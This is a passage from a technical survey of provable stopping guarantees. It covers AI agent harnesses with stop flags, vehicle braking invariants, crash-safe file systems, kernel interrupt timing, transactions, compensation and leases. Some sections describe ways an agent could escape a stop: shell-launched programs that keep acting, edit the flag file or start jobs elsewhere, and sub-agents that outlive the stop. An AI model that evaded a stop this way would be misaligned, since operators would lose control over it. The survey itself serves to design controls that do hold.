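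Applications run a Rust version of Cedar, not the Lean version, and Cedar's developers compare the two on millions of random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report that the proofs exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. Dobrin and Chmiel found that such comparisons can miss differences. When they moved their kernel from Python to Rust, all 1,000 comparison cases matched, but the first full daily comparison after deployment found nine differences.

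Cedar only evaluates the requests it receives, so the harness still has to query it before sending each call, report the correct mode and enforce its decision. A stop order may also arrive after Cedar has allowed a call and before the harness sends it. The harness needs the same lock as before to prevent this.

### Adding a stop flag

Moon and Varshney prove nothing about stop orders, but their method can be extended to them. Suppose both machines have a stop flag that an order sets and only an authorised restart clears. The policy then needs two additions:

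- If the flag is set before a step, the step produces no outside effect.
- An action from the model leaves the flag unchanged.

PocketFlow has four action types, so the proof needs four cases for each model output added to the sequence, whatever the actions' arguments. By induction, the flag stays set through any sequence of outputs until someone authorises a restart, and no effect begins before then. Khan's proof for SoundGate, which never releases an effect after cancellation, is similar.

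Every step in Moon and Varshney's machines begins with an action from the model, so a stop order has to be modeled carefully. If a designer represents the order's arrival by letting the abstract machine's flag go up by itself at any time, the proof can succeed for a harness that nobody can stop. This is because the second refinement condition requires only that the abstract machine can match whatever the concrete machine does. If the stop button isn't connected, the concrete flag never goes up, and the abstract machine can match this by leaving its own flag down.

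The remedy is to treat the stop order as an input to both machines, alongside the model's actions. Both machines must have a step for every input in every state, so the concrete machine must accept a stop order at any time. Its response to the order must match the abstract step that sets the flag. If paired states must have equal flags, the concrete machine must set its flag too.

The extended proof covers the five obligations unevenly:

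| Obligation | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No action from the model clears the flag, and the harness accepts an order in every state | That the order reaches the harness |
| Response | No effect begins once the flag is set | A limit in seconds from when the operator gives the order |
| Safe rest | Nothing | That the world is in a harmless condition |
| Permanence | The flag stays set whatever the model does | That the flag survives a crash or an automatic restart |
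| Reach | Sub-agents that use the same interface can't begin new effects | That the sub-agents end, or that jobs on other machines stop |

The proof of permanence is fairly easy to complete. The harness can store the flag where no tool can write to it, and read the flag when it starts up. The proof must then allow a starting state in which the flag is already set. Otherwise it describes a harness that loses the stop order whenever it restarts.

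Ensuring that the agent stops in a safe state takes separate work. The flag can make this harder, because a stop order that arrives halfway through a transfer blocks the credit after the debit has gone through. The proof also doesn't cover calls already in progress, because the flag controls only when effects begin.

### What a shell takes away

These results depend on a narrow interface. Suppose the designer adds a fifth action type, "run this command", where the command can be any text. The formal proof gains only one more case, in which the flag blocks new commands just as it blocks other actions.

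But a command can start any program. A program started before the stop order can keep writing files and sending data afterwards without going through the typed interface, so effect exclusivity does not hold. The program may also be able to edit the file that holds the flag, which would undermine access and permanence, or set up a job on another machine, which would undermine reach. The only remaining guarantee is that no new command begins after the stop. Moon and Varshney warn that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell itself guarantees.

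The harness can't solve this by inspecting each command first, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will have a particular effect. The harness could accept only commands from a fixed list, but then the agent would no longer have a general shell.

A common compromise is to run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no access to the flag. Results leave the sandbox only through typed actions, and a stop order both sets the flag and shuts down the sandbox. This restores the guarantee for effects outside the sandbox, as long as the isolation doesn't fail. Moon and Varshney note that operators audit production sandboxes but don't formally verify them, and they cite a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

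Narrower tools can sometimes replace the shell. A coding agent that needs a shell only to test its work could have a "run the tests" action instead. But tests are programs, so an agent that can edit them effectively has a shell again.

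## Which stopping guarantees have been proved for vehicles and machines?

A harness can prevent an agent from starting anything else by blocking every new call, but a car that receives no new commands keeps moving. For a moving machine, the hard part is therefore proving that it will come to rest safely.

Cutting the power can itself cause harm. Rainbow Robotics warns in its *emergency stop procedures* that the legs of its RBQ robot don't lock when the power goes off, so the robot can still slide, roll or fall on stairs or a slope. A humanoid robot is often unstable unless it is moving. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, cutting its power makes it fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

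The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* summarises:

- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine coasts to a halt.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control, then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a halt under control and keeps the power on to hold its position.

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually rest safely without power, but a robot that has to balance may not be able to. BSI, the British standards body, points out that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover balancing robots. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of a standard that would cover them.

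### The braking invariant

Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle. Let *d* be the gap, *v* the speed and *b* the deceleration that the brakes guarantee. Braking to a halt takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car travels *v*²/(2*b*). At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 m.

The car's controller makes a decision only once every *T* seconds. If it doesn't brake now, the car travels another *vT* before the next chance to brake. The controller may therefore let the car hold its speed only if

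*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*).

With *T* = 0.5 s, the required gap is 10 + 40 = 50 m.

An unverified planner could propose what the car should do. If it proposes holding the speed, the controller allows this only when the gap is at least 50 m, and otherwise brakes. Half a second later, the gap is still at least 40 m, so the brakes can stop the car in time. If the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the controller has to use the position and speed the car would reach. The car would travel 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 m to stop, so the required gap is 54.35 m.

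To turn this into an inductive proof, let *r* be the time left until the controller can next brake, with *r* = 0 while the car is braking. The invariant is *d* ≥ *vr* + *v*²/(2*b*). At constant speed, *d* and *vr* both shrink at *v* metres per second, and during braking *d* and *v*²/(2*b*) both shrink at that rate, so the inequality remains true in both cases. Holding the speed resets *r* to *T*, and the controller allows this only if the gap is large enough to satisfy the inequality after the reset. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the gap never falls below zero, whatever the planner proposes.

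This argument compares rates of change, so it doesn't require calculating the car's path. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove a similar result for a fixed critical position. KeYmaera X is designed for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

The invariant also covers a stop order, because it guarantees that the car can brake safely from every reachable state. If the order arrives just after a decision to hold 20 m/s, the car stops within 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 seconds. This counts as safe rest only if the car is safe standing in the road, and the proof considers only the obstacle ahead, not a lorry coming from behind.

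### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller (here, the planner) does the normal work, a verified controller (the brakes) serves as the fallback, and a switching rule (the test of the gap) determines which of them is in charge. As with shields for reinforcement learning and monitors for software agents, the proof holds whatever the planner does.

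The proof concerns the set of states from which the fallback works. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable set as a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves if the fallback starts inside it. For the car at the moment of decision, this set is all states with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). The switching rule has to act before the system leaves the set, so a common method is to shrink the set by a margin that allows for the fastest possible change in one time step. The car's margin at constant speed is *vT*, or 10 m.

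*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a design in which the set is instead an ellipsoid, and any controller may run while the system remains inside it. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller, so if the computer that runs both controllers crashes, the fallback may not run.

The recoverable set also determines how useful the machine is. If engineers can prove only that the brakes work from 100 m, the controller will brake at 100 m even though 50 m would be enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies how this set is described as the main constraint on safe switching rules.

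Some designs don't require describing the set in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the fallback with a check at run time. The system checks each proposed sequence of commands, and if it can't confirm that the sequence is safe, it follows a stored sequence that has already passed the check. In a case study of F-16 aircraft flying in groups, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

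Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff's fail-safe motion planning, published in 2021, applies run-time checks to cars in traffic. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a system of this kind, which pairs every planned path with a fail-safe path and calculates every place that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. The system accepts the fail-safe path only if it doesn't overlap any of those places. If the next plan fails the check, the car can follow the last fail-safe path that passed, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains for such systems in general.

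Engineers can prove before a self-driving car leaves that it will always have a checked path to fall back on, provided it has one at the start. The proof can't cover the individual paths, because they depend on traffic the car hasn't met yet. The guarantee also depends on the worst-case assumptions. If they rule out pedestrians on a motorway, the fail-safe path may lead the car into a pedestrian there.

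### Cars and trains

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that cars with a certain kind of cruise control never collide. The obstacle is now another moving car, which may brake at any moment. The follower's brakes guarantee a deceleration of *b*, while the leader may brake as hard as *B*. The invariant requires the follower's stopping point to lie behind the leader's:

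*x*_follower + *v*²_follower/(2*b*) < *x*_leader + *v*²_leader/(2*B*)

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, and the follower brakes at *b* = 5 m/s² and the leader at *B* = 8 m/s². The follower needs 40 m to stop and the leader 25 m, so the gap must exceed 15 m. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² for another half-second before braking, it needs 54.35 m to stop, so the rules allow this only if the gap exceeds 29.35 m. The rules always allow the follower to brake, so a driver can override the automatic control in an emergency.

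The two-car proof extends to any number of cars. Loos and colleagues prove that a car watching only the one directly ahead also stays safely behind every car further ahead. Reaction delays therefore can't add up along a line of cars and cause a crash. A car may change lanes or join the road if its new position satisfies the invariant with respect to the cars in front and behind.

Train control includes something closer to a stop order. Under level 3 of the European Train Control System, a radio controller gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a certain point. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) analyses a protocol in which the radio controller can also send an emergency message that makes the train brake, whatever its speed controller has chosen. Once the train has stopped, it stays in a failsafe state until its operator clears it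 manually.

The protocol addresses both response and permanence. The formal model that Platzer and Quesel start from includes the emergency message but no step that clears it, so it doesn't describe the restart. Stopping also isn't always safe, since a train on fire shouldn't stop in a tunnel.

The main claim is that a train never exceeds the speed limit at the end of its authority. A train with a braking deceleration of *b* needs (*v*² − *u*²)/(2*b*) metres to slow from *v* to *u*. At 0.7 m/s², slowing from 50 m/s to 20 m/s takes 1,500 m, so the train must start braking at least that far ahead, and even earlier to allow for the time between decisions. Platzer and Quesel found that the official specification left out constraints like these, although safety depends on them. If the authorities never overlap and every train stays inside its own, no two trains can collide, so a proof about one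 train covers any number of them.

A proof that a freight train will stop in time depends heavily on the physics it models. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) verifies controllers using a model that includes slopes, curves, air resistance and the gradual build-up of pressure in air brakes. For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 0.3 m/s² needs about 670 m to stop on level track. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², and the train needs about 990 m. A controller proved correct only for level track could let the train run over 300 m past the end of the track it is authorised to use.

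| Proof | Main assumptions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loos and colleagues | Each car receives accurate data about the car ahead within the reaction time, and its brakes work within known limits | Sensor errors and curved lanes |
| Platzer and Quesel | The radio controller issues authorities that don't overlap | Track slope and the build-up of air brakes |
| Kabra and colleagues | Slope and curvature have known bounds, and the controller can react within a known time | Scheduling and communication between trains |

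Ordinary accidents can violate these assumptions. If the car ahead hits a fallen tree, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and the cruise-control proof no longer guarantees that the car behind will avoid a collision.

### Emergency stops in industrial controllers

In factories and laboratories, emergency-stop logic usually runs on a programmable logic controller, a small computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, calculates its outputs and sets them. Much of this logic uses only yes-or-no values, so engineers can use model checking instead of reasoning about continuous motion.

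CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a tool that translates controller programs into formal descriptions and uses abstraction to reduce the number of states. *PLCverif* (2022) describes the tool and notes that many real controller programs are too complex for a plain search. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports the tool's use on a system that protects people from hazards at one of CERN's accelerators.

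One function in that system monitors the safety devices in an access zone, some of which have emergency handles. For each device, the function uses four yes-or-no values: whether the device is installed, whether it belongs to a given safety chain, whether it has a handle, and whether the handle is armed. Twenty devices would give 2⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to test. The function must report that a chain is safe if all the devices in the chain are in a safe state, and the model checker confirmed that it does.

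A function that always reported "safe" would also meet that requirement if it were read literally. For an emergency stop, the formal version must include the converse, that one pulled handle is enough to make the function report "unsafe". Even then, the proof covers only the calculation, and shutting down the accelerator also depends on the rest of the program, the wiring and the equipment.

### What happens with a learned controller?

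The strongest recent result for cars covers a neural network that chooses whether a car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car following their rules never hits another car in its lane, however long the trip. The proof allows braking power and reaction time to vary within known limits.

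Prebet and colleagues then applied the rules to a trained network in two ways. A monitor overrides an unsafe choice with a fallback, which is to brake when the other car is ahead. A shield selects the safe choice that the network ranks highest. In 1,000 simulations where the car ahead braked hard, the network alone crashed 99.6% of the time. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed.

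They also tried to prove that the network was safe without help. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) had shown how to do this. A verification tool checks whether the network makes a permitted choice in every state that satisfies the invariant. If the network passes, the guarantee for unlimited time also holds for the network, so the tool only has to check single decisions. In this case, the tool found 14,917 regions of states in which the network made an unsafe choice.

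Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with more examples of sudden braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations, but the tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations that started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard. The first 1,000 simulations had missed the situations that this network handled badly.

Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's "brake" command could speed the car up. By default, the command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and accelerate. They switched to a setting in which braking always slows the car, as their proof requires.

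Other work has had to simplify more. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), one tool couldn't handle unlimited time and another couldn't handle the equations of motion, so the researchers split the task into two parts, each of which left out something that mattered. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), it is also difficult to carry a network verifier's result into a theorem prover without taking that result on trust.

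Most of these proofs assume the obstacle's position is known. *Closing the Loop* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which a network must use images to stop the car before it reaches an obstacle up to 60 m away. A second network generates the images from the true distance and four small random inputs. Any proof would therefore cover only images this generator can produce, and might not apply in fog or with a dirty lens.

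*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) considers an emergency brake that relies on a learned obstacle detector. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake, so the analysis gives a probability of avoiding a collision instead of a guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception. A stop order that never reaches the controller is equivalent to a missed obstacle, and no proof about braking helps with that.

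### Why continuous motion can be easier than software

A car's braking proof is manageable even though the car's position can take infinitely many values. The model used by Prebet and colleagues has only eight changing quantities: the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars, and two quantities that track time. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for driving behind another car in about 15 seconds. The laws of motion firmly limit what can happen between decisions, and standing still is usually an acceptable safe state.

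Hybrid systems in general are much harder to verify. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (1998) that even some fairly simple classes have no algorithm that always determines whether a system can reach a given state. A real-valued variable can store a counter of any size, for example by representing *n* as 1/2ⁿ. A system with a few such variables can imitate any computer program, so the halting problem applies to it. As with software, this doesn't rule out a proof for a particular design.

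The arithmetic can also make a proof difficult. Kabra and colleagues found that the exact stopping distance of their train involves trigonometric functions, for which no general decision procedure exists. They instead used polynomials that never underestimate the distance, so the train may brake earlier than necessary but never too late.

A software agent lacks most of what makes these proofs manageable. Its state has far more than eight quantities, although a proof about stopping can leave out most of them. No physical law limits what someone else's server may do in the next half-second. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that the language of hybrid programs is cumbersome for complex decision logic, which is one reason to keep the planner outside the proof. Unlike a car, however, software has no momentum, and a harness can refuse the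 next call immediately.

The main difficulty for an agent is that it has no equivalent of a vehicle standing still. If it stops between a debit and the matching credit, the accounts stay wrong while it waits. A designer could copy the braking rule and allow the debit only if the harness can still complete or reverse the transfer after a stop. But unlike a car, which carries its own brakes, the harness depends on the bank's server, which may go down just after the debit.

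## Can software be stopped at any step without leaving work half done or still running?

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and then marks the order as paid in the shop's records. A car that has braked to a standstill is usually in an acceptable state, but this agent can come to rest between its two steps. It could stop in any of these states, depending on the order of the steps:

| Card charged? | Order marked paid? | Is it safe to stop here? |
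|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes, nothing has happened |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, the work is complete |
| Yes | No | No, the customer has paid for an order that the shop won't send, and a retry may charge the card again |
| No | Yes | No, the shop will send goods that nobody has paid for |
| Unknown | No | No, the agent sent the charge but stopped before an answer arrived |

The agent can save a note, "about to charge for order 512", before charging the card and delete it after marking the order. This is better than marking the order before the charge, which would only replace one unsafe state with another. If the agent stops between charging the card and marking the order, the records are still wrong, but ordinary code can find the note and repair them. A rest state is therefore acceptable if it is already safe or if a known procedure leads from it to a safe state. Someone may also interrupt that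 procedure, so it has to work from wherever it stopped.

### Crash safety

Developers of file systems and databases have long faced this problem because a computer can lose power at any moment. If a program is crash-safe, its stored data returns to a consistent state after a crash at any step. A crash is harder to handle than a stop order because the program gets no chance to clean up. An operator can therefore stop a crash-safe program by killing it and then running its recovery procedure.

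*Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presents the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. This proof probably comes closer than any other to showing that software can be safely interrupted at every step.

Ordinary proofs about programs use a precondition, which holds before a procedure runs, and a postcondition, which holds when it finishes. Neither describes the states in between. When a file system renames a file, it may create the new name before it removes the old one, and a crash between those steps leaves both names. Haogang Chen and his co-authors therefore also give each procedure a crash condition, which describes every state the disk could be in if the computer crashed during that procedure. For writing one block (a fixed-size piece of the disk), the crash condition is that the write either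 has or hasn't happened.

Real disks also delay and reorder writes. Until the file system waits for the disk to finish its pending writes, a crash may leave a block with its latest value or an earlier one. If ten blocks each have one unsaved change, a crash could leave the disk in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the proof has to cover them all.

FSCQ handles this with a write-ahead log. To change two blocks together, it takes three steps:

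1. It writes both new values to a separate area of the disk, the log.
2. It writes a commit record, which marks the log as complete.
3. It copies the two values to their proper places.

After a crash, the recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If the record is there, the procedure copies the values from the log and clears the log. If it isn't, the procedure only clears the log, and the old values remain. Whenever the crash happens, the disk ends up with both changes or neither.

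To prove this, the developers have to show that:

- the state before each step satisfies that step's precondition;
- each step's crash condition implies the crash condition of the whole procedure;
- the procedure's crash condition implies the precondition of recovery;
- recovery's own crash condition implies its own precondition.

The last condition ensures that a crash during recovery leaves the disk in a state from which recovery can start again, so the proof covers any number of crashes in a row. Like the proof for the example harness, this proof doesn't require a list of the possible runs.

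### What the FSCQ proof covers and what it cost

The theorem applies to each file-system call separately, so a program that changes two files with two calls can still stop with only one of them changed. FSCQ also lacks support for multiple processors, and every call saves its changes to disk before it returns, which is slower than the usual practice of saving later. The proof assumes that the disk writes each block completely or not at all. It also assumes that other software is correct, including the Haskell compiler and runtime and some unproved code that connects FSCQ to Linux.

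FSCQ and its proofs total about 31,000 lines, roughly ten times as many as a comparable teaching file system in C, although this includes general proof tools. Several researchers worked on it for about a year and a half, and checking the proofs took 11 hours on a laptop-class processor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the specifications and proofs took far more work than the code.

They also tested the finished system, because a specification can be incomplete. They recorded the disk writes from a short series of file operations and built 320 disks that a crash could have left behind. After recovery, these disks gave only ten distinct results, all consistent.

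Later changes took less work when the design kept them from spreading to other layers. Adding delayed disk writes meant changing over half of the log's code and proofs, but nothing in the layers above it. An agent harness could benefit from the same structure, with a small verified log underneath and the complicated parts on top.

Most of this carries over to an agent's own files and notes, but not to the card company's records. FSCQ's recovery procedure can read the whole disk, and nothing else changes the disk while the procedure runs. A harness can't read the card company's database, and other people keep using it after the agent stops.

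### How soon can an operating system respond?

Crash safety doesn't limit how long a stop takes. The strongest work on stopping time concerns seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and switches between programs. seL4's developers have proved that its C code behaves as specified. On such a system, a stop order from a button or a network card begins as an interrupt, a hardware signal for the processor to leave its current work.

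seL4 doesn't respond to interrupts while its own code is running, which made the correctness proof easier. During long operations, it checks for waiting interrupts at chosen places called preemption points. The longest possible wait is therefore the longest stretch of kernel code without such a check, plus the time to pass the interrupt to the program that handles it.

Blackham, Shi and colleagues calculated this bound for an 800 MHz Arm processor in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011). They extracted the paths through the compiled kernel, assigned worst-case times to its instructions, and used a solver to find the slowest path. They supplied limits for the kernel's 56 loops by hand and ruled out some slow paths that could never occur. The slowest remaining path, which deletes a collection of up to 1,024 address spaces, took 1,634.8 microseconds. Passing on the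 interrupt takes at most another 104.7 microseconds, for a total of about 1.74 milliseconds. If the designer rules out operations such as deletion while the system is running, the bound falls to 492.1 microseconds.

More preemption points shorten the wait, but each one lets the kernel stop in a state that it previously only passed through. *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel* (Blackham, Shi and Heiser, 2012) describes changes that cut the longest system call (a program's request to the kernel) from 3,851 to 332 microseconds. One change let the kernel pause while creating a batch of objects, which broke an invariant about free memory. The paper estimates that re-verification would take about nine person-months, and it recommends building long operations from small steps that each leave a simple, valid state.

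When an interrupt cuts such an operation short, the kernel returns normally with part of the work done, and the program later repeats the request as a new call. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) explain in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* that this also suits the correctness proof, which doesn't allow a kernel function to stop abruptly. An agent that has to email 5,000 customers could work the same way, recording each email and checking for a stop order before the next.

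| Analysis | Permitted operations | Longest wait or kernel run |
|---|---|---|
| Blackham and colleagues, 800 MHz | All | 1.74 ms |
| Blackham and colleagues, 800 MHz | No creation or deletion of objects | 0.49 ms |
| Sewell and colleagues, 532 MHz | General use, with a limit on object size | 6.35 million cycles, or 11.9 ms |
| Sewell and colleagues, 532 MHz | Fixed set of objects | 532,000 cycles, or 1.0 ms |

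Sewell and his co-authors derived their loop limits by automated proof instead of supplying them by hand. Their bounds are longer partly because they analysed the verified version of the kernel, which lacked the extra preemption points. They also treated three message-cancelling operations as if they already contained such points, so the bounds depended on unfinished work.

These bounds are conservative. *WCET*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a safe bound for one Arm chip that is about four times the longest time observed.

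Timing guarantees can also go out of date. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, report that seL4 has lost its hard timing guarantees because the kernel has changed, the old analysis tool is no longer maintained, and Arm for a time stopped publishing the instruction times that the calculation needs. A new analysis covers the whole kernel on a RISC-V processor, but its result of 21 million cycles is only a rough estimate because it still uses placeholder values, such as ten repetitions for every loop. The researchers expect to have sound instruction times in early 2027.

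### Why a remote call has no such bound

Analysts can bound how long seL4 takes because they have all of its code, a limit for each loop and a worst-case time for each instruction. They have none of these for a call to a bank's server. The request may wait behind other customers' requests, the server may restart halfway through, and the network may deliver the answer late or never.

When a call times out, the harness stops waiting, but this doesn't stop the server's work. A bank could promise to reject any payment it hasn't begun within 30 seconds, and a proof about the harness could then assume that promise. Without such a promise, the proof can bound only the time at which the harness sends its last call.

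Even seL4's time bound covers only part of a stop. After the kernel passes on the interrupt, the program that receives it must still cancel the agent's waiting calls, and that program needs its own time bound.

### Making it safe to repeat a call

When the agent restarts and finds a note about order 512, the recovery code has to find out whether the charge went through. The usual solution is to make the charge idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The agent picks a unique key, saves it in the note and sends it with the charge. If the card company receives the same key twice, it charges the card once and returns the original result both times.

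Recovery can then repeat the charge with the saved key, mark the order as paid and delete the note. If recovery is interrupted, it can start again from the beginning, as FSCQ's can. This works only while the card company keeps the key on record, so a person may need to check a note that is several weeks old.

If the original charge request never arrived, repeating it would charge the customer after the operator had ordered the agent to stop. Recovery could instead check whether the card company has processed the key, and delete the note if it hasn't. But the original request might still be in transit and arrive just after the check. To prevent this, the card company would need to offer a way to cancel the key, so that any later request with that key fails. Recovery could then cancel the key, check whether the charge went through, and correct the records without risking a late charge.

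### Holding effects back until the end

For some tasks, the harness can delay every outside effect until the whole task is ready. A transaction is a group of changes that a system either commits (makes final together) or abandons. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction, which commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise the system must roll back or compensate for what the agent has done, so that no invalid effects remain.

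In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind. The agent's file changes go to a temporary copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and calls to outside services wait in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the file changes, messages and calls together. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages and calls; otherwise, it discards them all.

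If a stop order arrives before the commit, the operator can discard the work, and the outside world will be unchanged. Zheng Chen and the other developers of Cordon tested rollback by running five prepared failures, undoing them and checking that the agent could resume. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks passed. They also ran 45 workflows, each containing a policy violation. An ordinary agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45, methods based on existing defences prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. The developers constructed these workflows themselves, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

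They list nine invariants, including that an abandoned transaction restores every reversible change. They support this with tests rather than a proof, and describe their transaction as an operational boundary, not a formal model. Khan's SoundGate has machine-checked proofs, but these cover whether an effect may go out, not how to undo it.

Stops during the commit are harder to handle. Cordon can make local file changes permanent as one unit, but it releases outside effects separately. If the outbox contains a debit at one bank and a credit at another, a stop between the two releases still leaves the transfer half done. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an effect it may already have released unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash cuts off a command partway through, Cordon requires a manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. This is a sensible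 design, but a person has to sort out the result of some stops.

### Undoing what has already happened

An agent can't always wait until the end to act. It may have to book a flight before it knows which nights to book a hotel, so the harness needs a way to cancel the flight. The cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the approach to sagas, a database technique that splits a long job into short transactions and gives each a compensating action. If the job stops after three transactions, the system runs their three compensating actions, usually in reverse order.

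Recent agent systems get their compensating actions from different sources. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write them when it constructs the workflow, while STRATUS (2026) has an undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these rollbacks only after they have run. For a stop order, fixing each tool's compensating action in advance, in ordinary code, would be safer because the clean-up wouldn't depend on a model.

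Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (about 6%).

Compensation also has limits that better engineering can't remove. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. Suppose one agent credits $100 to an empty account and another spends $60 of it. Reversing the credit would leave the account $60 overdrawn. Even an exact refund doesn't restore everything, since the customer may have missed another payment while the money was gone.

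Choosing the order of the steps can reduce the problem. The agent should do everything reversible first, then the irreversible step, and then only steps it can repeat until they succeed. For example, an agent planning a trip could reserve a hotel room with free cancellation, buy a non-refundable ticket, and then update the traveller's calendar. If it stops before buying the ticket, the harness cancels the room. If it stops after buying it, the harness updates the calendar.

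A proof could then use the invariant that, at every point, the harness can either undo everything done so far or finish everything that remains. The invariant fails between two irreversible steps, such as buying two non-refundable tickets from different airlines, because the harness can't undo the first purchase and may not be able to make the second. No recovery procedure can fix that, so the designer has to avoid such a plan or accept the risk.

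To prove that an agent can be stopped safely, engineers would have to assume that each tool's compensating action works. They could then prove that the harness always has a record of the effects it has released and a compensating action for each. This proof would be useful, but the assumption would remain its weak point.

### Work that outlives the agent

Stopping an agent may not stop its sub-agents, which may run on other machines, or the jobs it has scheduled, which may start long after it ends. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a problem can seem to be over because a dashboard is quiet, while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut agents off from the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop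 the agents' own processes.

An operator can send a stop message to every sub-agent, but the network can lose messages. Asking for confirmation doesn't fully solve this. If no confirmation arrives, the operator can't tell whether the stop message or the reply was lost, and a second attempt can fail the same way. A sub-agent may also have started another one that isn't on the operator's list.

An operator can stop sub-agents without reaching each one by giving them leases, which are permissions to act that expire unless somebody renews them. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent. To stop a sub-agent, the operator makes sure that nobody renews its lease. A network failure could block a stop command, but it also blocks renewals, so the sub-agent still stops when its lease expires.

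### How long a 60-second permission lasts

Suppose each lease lasts 60 seconds, the sub-agent's clock may run up to 0.1% slow, and no call takes longer than 30 seconds. When the slow clock has counted 60 seconds, the true time is at most

60/0.999 ≈ 60.06 seconds.

The sub-agent may begin a call just before that, and the call may take another 30 seconds. All effects therefore end within about 90.1 seconds of the last renewal, even if no stop message reaches the sub-agent.

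The sub-agent must start counting when it requests a renewal, not when the answer arrives. If the answer took 20 seconds and the sub-agent started counting only when it arrived, the limit would grow to about 110 seconds. The request always comes before the grant, so counting from the request gives a safe bound however slow the network is.

The argument is also an inductive invariant. Let *t* be the true time since the last grant, *w* the time on the sub-agent's clock since the matching request, and *a* the true age of any call still running. The invariant has two parts:

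- *w* ≥ 0.999*t*
- 0.999(*t* − *a*) ≤ 60 for every running call

As time passes, *t* and *a* grow equally and *w* grows at least 0.999 times as fast, so both parts stay true. A new call has *a* = 0 and may begin only if *w* < 60, so it satisfies the second part. A renewal resets *t* to zero, which can only make both parts easier to meet. Since *a* is at most 30, the second part implies *t* ≤ 90.06 while any call is running.

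Engineers could write this in TLA+, the language that the model checker TLC reads. Leslie Lamport showed in *Real-Time Model Checking Is Really Simple* (2005) that an ordinary variable for the current time is enough to describe such deadlines. The search would have to count time in whole units and limit how far the clocks can run, whereas the inductive proof covers every duration. Either check would apply only to the design, a limitation that Haogang Chen and colleagues point out for TLA in general.

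### Sub-agents of sub-agents

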